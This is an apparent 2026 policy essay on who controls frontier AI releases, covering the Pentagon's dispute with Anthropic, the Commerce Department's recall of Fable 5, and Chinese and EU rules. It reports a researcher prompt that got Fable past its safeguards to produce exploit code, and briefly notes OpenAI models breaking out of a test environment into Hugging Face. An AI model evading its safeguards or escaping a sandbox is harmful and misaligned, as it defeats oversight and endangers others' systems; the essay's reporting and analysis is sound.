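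The courts disagreed most directly about why the government acted. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly, which the First Amendment forbids. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael complained in his memo about its hostility in the press. The Pentagon had worked under similar restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk, and it first threatened a designation after the argument became public.

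The D.C. Circuit found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years without penalty, and the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), written before either final ruling, offers some support for this view, arguing that a company's refusal to do something is not itself speech, though the company may speak about its reasons. For that reason, employers with religious objections to covering contraception, such as the retailer Hobby Lobby, mostly relied on a religious freedom statute.

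Both courts knew that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Anthropic spoke publicly. The D.C. Circuit took this as a sign that the speech had not bothered officials much. Lin concluded that officials wanted to punish the company publicly and then quietly make a deal with it.

Each court is probably right about part of what happened. The break would not have happened without the refusal, since years of advocacy had not caused one. But a failed negotiation does not explain why the Treasury and the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why a military contractor could not use it for unrelated private business. Those measures make more sense as a warning to other companies. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion from Pentagon work, which a contract dispute explains better. But officials made both designations on the same day and in the same dispute, so their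 motives for the two were probably not entirely separate.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the petition argues that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor. It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the Act's notice requirements, that the ruling conflicts with the court's own precedents on due process, and that the judges ignored direct evidence of retaliation.

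*Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026). That argument is hard to reconcile with the importance the government attached to the case in September, when the Pentagon's spokesman announced that the ruling completely validated its position.

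Full courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full D.C. Circuit has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling also improve Anthropic's chances. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

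### Lawful use and the right to refuse

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability for war. Congress and the courts decide what is lawful, and voters can replace the president and Congress but not Amodei. The America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that accountable officials should make decisions about the conduct of war, and that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a danger even if it means no harm. A commander using models from four companies could also face four sets of private rules, and might discover during an attack that one of them applied. Anthropic's reported offer to take calls about exceptions probably made this worry worse, because a commander cannot wait for a company's answer.

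Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier may turn down a deal and should lose only that deal. Companies often refuse contract terms, and Amodei accepted that the Pentagon might choose another supplier and offered to help with the change. If a supplier that admits its product is unsafe for some purpose can lose business across the government, other suppliers will learn to hide their doubts, and the military will know less about what it is buying. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

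These positions are compatible up to a point. The Pentagon can insist on its clause and Anthropic on its restrictions, and the two can stop doing business. Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another vendor. Government lawyers replied that ending Anthropic's own contract would not be enough, because other contractors build Claude into what they sell to the Pentagon. This is a real problem, but Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules already deal with unwanted subcontractors, and that Michael's memo never mentioned the issue. The remaining exclusion does address the subcontractor problem, whereas Hegseth's boycott went well beyond it.

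The Pentagon's argument is weaker on surveillance than on weapons. The public can usually find out about a war, but intelligence agencies may interpret surveillance law in secret, so voters may not know what to object to. Anthropic's restriction would have protected people in the meantime, but only from surveillance that used Claude, and only for as long as Anthropic chose to keep it.

### Exclusion without compulsion

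The government has established, for now, that it can exclude a supplier over the supplier's terms. The surviving ban covers Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon, but the rest of the federal government can still buy Claude. After months of pressure, Anthropic still had both restrictions in its terms, and the Pentagon had lost access to a model that Hegseth admired.

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has ruled on whether that law can make a developer drop its restrictions. Lin thought the threat undermined the government's case, since Anthropic could hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to it. She was right about sabotage, because anyone who truly feared that Anthropic would poison its models would not force its engineers to build one for the most sensitive military uses. But a supplier can be both essential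 and unreliable, and a government might want to compel it for that reason.

The government also still wanted Anthropic's products. In April, White House officials met Amodei to discuss Mythos, the company's new model, and according to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency was beginning to use it. The agency is part of the Defense Department, whose exclusion of Anthropic was in force at the time. The D.C. Circuit considered such continuing work too limited to matter, but the work suggests that officials will make exceptions to a ban when a model is good enough.

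It is hard to tell from this case how much pressure a developer can withstand. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. But Lin blocked the widest measures after four weeks, so the effect of a lasting boycott is unknown. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might have quietly dropped its restrictions before the deadline, and without a lawsuit the public might never have heard about it. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared being treated like Anthropic.

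The Pentagon could also turn to other developers. If OpenAI and Google had insisted on the same two restrictions, Hegseth would have had to accept them, rely on weaker models or find out in court whether the Defense Production Act gave him the power he had threatened to use.

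## Who decides when a frontier model is released in the United States

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about the terms for one customer. A second dispute in the same months involved more companies and was about when new models could be released to anyone. In April 2026, an American developer could release or withhold a model without asking the government. By July, Anthropic had withdrawn two models and OpenAI had delayed a third because federal officials wanted them to, although Congress had passed no law giving officials the authority to decide.

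### Anthropic chooses the first users

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to put it on general sale. Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

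The aim was to give defenders a head start before attackers had similar tools, but it also left a private company to decide whose software got repaired first. Anthropic seems to have recognised this problem, since it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work. On 2 June the company extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, after several weeks of work with the US government and others, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

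At first, the government asked only to test models. On 5 May its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards might hide. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Axios, citing the New York Times, reported that some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block them.

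### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409 came close to that position on paper, since it invited developers to share models early but authorised no licensing. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that officials had argued for weeks over how strict and how mandatory the testing should be. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* notes that an unsigned draft had asked developers to submit models 90 days ahead, and that the final order cut this to 30.

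The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and design the voluntary framework for the government's 30 days of early access. The agencies also had to set a threshold on the tests above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* adds that developers and the government would together choose the "trusted partners" who received a model next. Anthropic had made that choice itself in April, so the order gave officials a role in choosing early recipients as well as in testing models.

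Eight days later Dario Amodei asked for a stronger measure, mandatory testing by a qualified third party for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

### How a ban on foreign users became a recall

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released its new model in two versions, Fable 5 for the public and the less restricted Mythos 5. Amazon researchers then found a prompt that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, while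 Anthropic says the order took effect immediately.

The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not to permanent residents. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have cut off the foreigners inside the country, so Anthropic's only quick way to comply was to suspend both models for everyone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

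Export law gives the Commerce Department no general power to stop Americans from using an American product at home, but a ban by nationality had that effect. Officials may have wanted this. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

Sacks said the weakness could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. A security researcher quoted in R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* thought the Amazon team had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic chose and ran its own tests, so they are not neutral evidence. But it named the models, so others can check its claim, whereas the government's letter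 gave no details of the danger. If Anthropic was right about Kimi, keeping foreigners away from Fable could not have kept this technique from them.

The government could still reasonably have worried about what else might get through. A filter that fails on a harmless request may fail on a harmful one, and officials had seen this filter in public use for only a few days. That is a reason for urgent testing, though the same reason would apply to other companies' models. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that recalling models over narrow weaknesses like this one would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

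Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. The government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable became available again the next day.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued existing work, but DW reports that a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, seen by Reuters, tied the lifting of the controls to commitments from Anthropic. Lutnick wrote publicly that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), a much broader aim than fixing one weakness in a filter.

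### The legal basis for the withdrawal

Commerce relied on an "is informed" letter, as it often had for chip sales to China, but a ban covering almost every foreigner in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One covers exports for military intelligence purposes in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter did not explain which military intelligence uses Fable would serve, or why the ban should also apply to people from other countries, such as Canadians. The other provision, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, fits better, but both depend on something being exported.

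For foreigners inside the United States, the question is whether using Fable counts as a "release" of the technology to them. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count by itself, and Fable's users never see its weights or source code.

Commerce could reply that a model's answers can give the technology away through distillation, in which a competitor asks the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay responds by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules don't treat giving the running version to a foreigner in the United States as a release. It is hard to see why the possibility of slow reconstruction should make a chatbot's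 answers a release when it doesn't have that effect for other software.

Rozenshtein considered the government's authority plausible, partly because a model's answers might be controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. That theory is harder to apply to the letter, which became public the day after he wrote and restricted the models without mentioning particular answers. The rules also exempt widely available software, which gives Anthropic another possible defence.

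Anthropic complied and negotiated. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably made the case much less urgent. The government could therefore use the same power again, and neither it nor the developers deciding whether to obey would know if that power would be upheld in court.

### GPT-5.6 and the approved list

Before Fable had returned, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve it.

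On 26 June OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to need the government's approval for each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* described the arrangement more mildly, saying the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It also said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems.

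CAISI did more testing while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, during which OpenAI made many changes. OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government's leadership, and it released the model to everyone on 9 July.

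*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a White House official denied there had been any approval. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that the companies alone make decisions about releases.

Later in July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house for information about security flaws. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the government would now have to approve the companies on Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists of early users, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House again said participation was voluntary. It isn't clear how far the reported approvals went in practice. By October Anthropic was inviting security teams to apply for three levels of access to its models' hacking abilities, which suggests the company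 still chose at least some of the users itself.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but refused to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classified the hacking tests and the threshold, but not the framework itself. An official answered that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling", according to Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

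People briefed at a White House meeting on 4 August described parts of the framework to Axios (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it, so the framework would affect internal use as well as release.

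The framework excludes open models, which leaves a large gap if the purpose is to keep hacking tools from attackers. But a voluntary American framework could do little about Chinese developers, and restricting only American open models might lead users to switch to Chinese ones.

The secrecy also affects competition between developers. The companies at the meeting know roughly what officials want, while those left out have to guess, according to a complaint reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

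### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to de facto licensing, in which companies need approval in practice although no law requires it. He accepts that no single step creates such a system. But the government had just taken Anthropic's product off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an order.

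Dean Ball, who had worked in the Trump administration, reached the same conclusion. Ball's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, adds that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval, including the officials giving it. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, and the company has an obvious interest in the subject. Still, the argument is less likely to be merely partisan when both a critic of the president and a former member of his administration make it.

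The White House is right that no law requires companies to get its permission before releasing a model. But in defending the government, Sacks says officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable, and forced it to act when it declined. If that is accurate, compliance was not really voluntary. Anthropic says it had little warning and no details. That version supports Conner less well, because a company cannot defy a request it hasn't clearly received.

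OpenAI's behaviour is weaker evidence. It had been working with officials on GPT-5.6 since before the Fable order and already thought it might have to stagger the release. It also said that cooperating was the quickest way to a broad launch. OpenAI may have cooperated partly because it feared an export control, but it may also have hoped to shape the new framework or wanted to keep a large customer happy.

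"De facto licensing" therefore seems a fair description of how the government treated the most capable closed models in June and July. It is harder to say whether it still applies, because the framework is secret and companies have reasons not to publicise disagreements with officials. The description would be much less convincing if a developer released a covered model over the government's objections and kept it on sale.

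Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a permit scheme with no statute behind it. An informal system appeals to officials because a request that a company accepts gives a court much less to review. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after customers had started using the product.

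### The security case for early review

The government may still have been right to look at these models first. Anthropic itself said Mythos could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and a developer cannot undo the theft of a database or damage to a power grid with an update. Early review gives software makers time to fix the flaws a model finds. Government testers may also know of threats that a company does not, and a company deciding alone will be under commercial pressure to launch before its rivals.

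The Fable episode suggests, though, that early review cannot catch every problem. The American and British governments had both examined Fable before its release, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington, yet Amazon's researchers found a new way round its safeguards within days. The government therefore also needs a sensible way to respond to problems that appear after release. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, calls for remedies in proportion to the problem. In Fable's case, Commerce might have asked Anthropic to send every cybersecurity question to a weaker model until the new filter was ready, which would have left students and accountants unaffected.

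Delay also creates security risks, because defenders without access to the best model keep using software with flaws it could have found. On the day of CNBC's report about approved lists, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks, who had defended the action against Fable, now warned that America could lose the AI race by imposing too many rules on itself. One benchmark does not show that Kimi K3 was equally good at hacking, but delaying an American model by a few weeks improves safety less as foreign models get closer to matching it.

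### De Mooy's five questions

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) accepts that security review before release is reasonable and asks how to tell a governed process from officials' discretion. A governed process has public rules, reviews that end on time and someone accountable for the result, while discretion depends on relationships and often on politics. De Mooy proposes five things that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to find out.

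A classified threshold determines which models are covered, and the government shares it with developers only "as appropriate". De Mooy points out that under export rules for encryption, the government published the key lengths that triggered control but kept its assessment methods secret. Training compute could serve as a similar public screen, and an earlier federal rule used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But De Mooy would use such a number only as a first screen, because further training that takes little compute can add dangerous abilities without crossing it.

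**How long can review last, and what happens when time runs out?** The order's 30 days cover only the period before trusted partners get a model, not the wait between their access and public release, which was 13 days for GPT-5.6. OpenAI had previewed that model to officials for about a month before partners got it, so the whole process took around six weeks. De Mooy wants a model to go on sale when the time expires unless officials name a legal power for holding it back and give their reasons.

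De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations approved for early access and finds no published criteria for choosing them. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the GPT-5.6 list was secret and nobody could apply to join it. Anthropic also chose at its own discretion in April, but it named its main partners and had no other means of punishing the companies it left out. Conner imagines a president giving early access to one political party before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but a secret list would make it difficult to find out.

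Anthropic received a letter without specific reasons and had to negotiate with the department that sent it. To help developers contest wrong decisions, De Mooy wants them to have a written explanation, a stated way to get the restriction lifted and an appeal to a different authority. Anthropic got its product back in under three weeks, sooner than it could have through most lawsuits. A smaller company without Anthropic's spare technical staff and close contacts across the government might have waited longer.

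After the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Most of what outsiders know about the two cases comes from the companies, leaks and a letter that Bloomberg obtained. De Mooy asks for yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, none of which would help an attacker.

The process does badly on all five of De Mooy's questions, with partial credit for the 30-day limit. Her questions concern procedure, not the quality of the testing, so a process could satisfy all of them and still approve a dangerous model. Officials facing a new threat in April also had little time to write careful rules. That excuse is stronger for June than for August, when they had finished the rules and chose to keep them private.

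### The rules that are public

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

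Three states have gone further by making some duties compulsory. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and, for the Illinois audits, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Measure | Compulsory? | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | Internal safety teams, outside auditors, minimum internal controls | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
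| California SB 53 | Yes | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The Accord should bring in auditors a year before Illinois requires them, but it is voluntary, so a company can drop its commitment without breaking the law. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic spends that much on computing in about 15 minutes, so bad publicity is probably the greater deterrent. The state laws do better than the federal framework on De Mooy's tests, because anyone can read who must comply and by when. But they mainly require companies to explain their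 precautions and report failures, and they leave the release decision to the developer.

The White House has opposed stricter state rules. A December 2025 executive order directed officials to work with Congress on a national framework that would override conflicting state AI laws, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). If Congress overrode those laws without setting public rules for release, developers would have fewer written duties but would still have to guess what federal officials wanted.

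Several proposals in Congress would give release decisions a basis in law. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants the decisions made by a civilian agency whose work the public can see and question. An intelligence agency such as the NSA would know more about foreign hackers, but it is used to working in secret. Conner would let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote of Congress. Court review matters more here than De Mooy's requirement that officials name a legal power, because Commerce did cite its powers in the Fable letter, but nobody independent had checked whether they applied.

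## How China, Europe and other countries divide control

In the American disputes, the government faced companies that it could regulate, buy from and, in effect, shut down. Most governments have no such companies. Segal counts forty notable AI models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, and China had 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries.

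| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the developers? | Founders, staff and private investors | Mostly founders and technology companies, with smaller state holdings | Mostly foreigners, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese |
| Who may stop a release? | The developer, and officials on disputed legal grounds | The internet regulator, before launch | The European Commission, within the EU |
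| Who controls compute? | A few companies, subject to export law | Companies and the state, both short of advanced chips | Mostly American cloud companies |
| What can a company refuse? | Contract terms, at the risk of exclusion | Many commercial requests, but not registration | To sell in the EU at all |

### Who owns Chinese developers

According to Segal, Chinese AI companies' interests sometimes differ from the state's, but the Communist Party sets the long-term strategy and steers private effort towards it. This view is more moderate than the common claim that the state fully controls the companies.

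Share registers don't support the stronger version. *Built and Owned* (2026), by the commercial data firm WireScreen, traces the owners of five leading start-ups through Chinese filings. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has an 81.6% economic interest in its Chinese operating company, and Yang Zhilin holds 51.8% of Moonshot's. State holdings are smaller and harder to see. Moonshot's register lists no government body, but WireScreen followed each fund back to its investors and found eighteen government bodies that together hold 18.1%. A national AI fund has 0.28% of DeepSeek, though it is the only outside investor with a vote under the reported terms of a June funding round.

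A vote that small cannot defeat Liang's, so the fund probably invested for another reason. The Wire China suggests that the state is coordinating DeepSeek's products with the rest of the AI supply chain. According to *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026), DeepSeek at first avoided outside money and later favoured state-backed investors mainly because they could provide computing infrastructure. A shortage of chips thus seems to have given the state an opportunity to invest in a company that it did not own.

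*Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) found a similar pattern in the constitutions and contracts of older firms such as Baidu and iFlytek. The state usually holds a minority stake and gains influence through board seats and preferred shares, while the founders run the business. Cheng and Lim acknowledge that public documents cannot reveal every channel of influence. A phone call from an official, for example, would not appear in them.

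### Registration before release

China has required generative AI services to undergo review before release since August 2023. A service needs a security assessment before it opens to the public, and its output must be consistent with "core socialist values", according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) explains that the Cyberspace Administration of China can take down public services that skip the required filing. According to Digital Policy Alert, the agency had accepted 796 services by the end of February 2026, and it added 72 in the next two months.

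In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 records from the registration system and found that private companies had filed most of the models every year since 2023. This is good evidence of who builds models in China, but it doesn't show who controls them, because a company can own a project and still take orders about it.

Registration in China usually takes two to five months, longer than the roughly six weeks American officials spent on GPT-5.6. But the Chinese registry mostly records families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear as a single entry, and later versions rarely appear. It also excludes internal use, military research and services abroad. Officials therefore have firm control over whether a company may offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, but much less control over how capable its next model is.

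Local governments pay companies to register, so one part of the state subsidises applications that another part has to judge. Qian reports that Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) to attract more filings.

### The sale of Manus

Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore, and Meta bought it for $2 billion in December 2025. On 27 April 2026 China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the investment and told the parties to withdraw from the deal. The commission's statement was one line long, according to *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026). By then Meta had integrated Manus's operations, according to the law firm O'Melveny (2026).

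Although the company had moved, its founders were still within China's reach. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reports that Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao had been unable to leave the country since March. Lin describes the order as Beijing's first use of foreign investment review to undo a completed purchase, and expects every Chinese founder with international plans to take note.

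A Chinese AI company can spend years choosing its own products and investors and still not be free to decide who buys it. American law also lets the government block foreign purchases of sensitive companies. The Manus case is more distinctive because Chinese officials confined the founders while reviewing the sale.

### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export control list. The proposal would ban exports of six, including models trained on the state's most sensitive data and tools for generating malicious code, and require licences for the other 17. According to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the Commerce Ministry argues that criminals or hostile groups could use such technology against power grids, defence systems and government networks. American officials gave much the same reason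 for restricting Fable.

A large model's weights, source code and design would need a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance or usage.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of it. Four had passed the parameter threshold, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. The ranking condition is the vaguest, because the draft names no ranking body and a company might not know that its model qualifies until after release.

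The open-source exemption covers only technology already in the public domain, so anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it. The controls would still apply to a new open-weight model above the thresholds. Its developer might get an "automatic" licence, which according to the ministry would let the export go ahead once the company had registered it. Registration would be a light burden, but officials would learn of a release before it happened, and they could tighten the procedure later. Technologies on the banned list would not qualify for an automatic licence, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

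Under the draft Chinese rules, foreigners could still use restricted models through an app or website, but installing one on servers abroad would count as an export. The draft is clearer on this point than the American letter of June, which treated merely using Fable as something export law could cover. The licensing rules were still a draft in late November, but exporters had to register exports of the listed technologies from the day of the announcement.

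### What Chinese companies decide for themselves

The best evidence against full state control is that companies have done things Beijing discouraged. In 2025 the government began a campaign against "involution", the ruinous price-cutting common in Chinese industries. Lin reports that in 2026 DeepSeek nonetheless announced a permanent 75% price cut for its V4-Pro model. Lin also argues that Chinese developers publish their models' weights because it wins them users cheaply, and that no official told them to. In 2023 regulators softened their proposed rules on generative AI after companies objected.

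Lin, by contrast, recalls that Beijing cancelled the $37 billion share sale of Ant Group, Jack Ma's finance company, a month after Ma publicly criticised regulators, and that it also fined Alibaba, which Ma founded, $2.75 billion. More recently, Beijing has stopped companies from buying advanced American chips that they could have bought legally, to create demand for Huawei's. Chips are the resource these companies most lack, so blocking the purchases is a much bigger intrusion than lecturing them about prices.

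Events since the October draft are harder to interpret. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their newest models, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights. The draft did not legally require any of these changes. The companies may have been obeying early, which the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, calls "proactive alignment". They may also have been worried about the danger. Tencent's chief AI scientist said publicly that models would soon be able to do real harm, and Anthropic had limited access to Mythos in April without being ordered to. Alibaba also had a commercial reason, since a company that keeps its weights can charge for access.

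Chinese companies seem to make most technical and commercial decisions, any of which the state can overrule, and the companies know it. "Full control" fairly describes the state's power to overrule companies, but not how most decisions are made. The claim of full control would look much weaker if a large Chinese developer openly refused an order, as Anthropic refused Hegseth's, and kept its business.

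### Europe's powers over other countries' companies

The European Union regulates AI extensively but has few frontier developers. Its AI Act has bound providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and have a model taken off the market, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can evaluate models before release, although the Act does not require developers to wait for the Commission's approval.

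The office first used these powers on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent binding questions about safety to developers it did not name, and asked more than 30 companies for overdue summaries of their training data.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from July 2026, delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI but not enforcement against general-purpose models. Rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, now start in December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products start in August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For now, the EU therefore has more power under the Act over OpenAI than over a European employer that uses OpenAI's model to screen applicants.

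Whether it can use that power is less certain. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

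More fundamentally, the EU can only threaten to take a model away from its own people. The threat is strong when a company wants European customers and Europeans can switch to something similar. It weakens as one model pulls ahead, because a ban would then hurt European businesses too. The Act also gives the Commission no way to make an American company keep supplying a model, or to make the US government allow it.

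### Countries buying a place

Several governments are spending money to gain the control that law alone does not give them. The usual name for this goal is AI sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the AI it depends on.

India's main effort is the IndiaAI Mission, which provides public computing power and supports private developers such as Sarvam AI. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) gives its budget as about $1.14 billion. That would cover roughly ten days of Anthropic's computing at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Kalash points to reports that the government may take a small stake in Sarvam in return for its support. Unlike a share of a foreign company, such a stake could give India some say over a domestic one, but Sarvam would still need imported chips.

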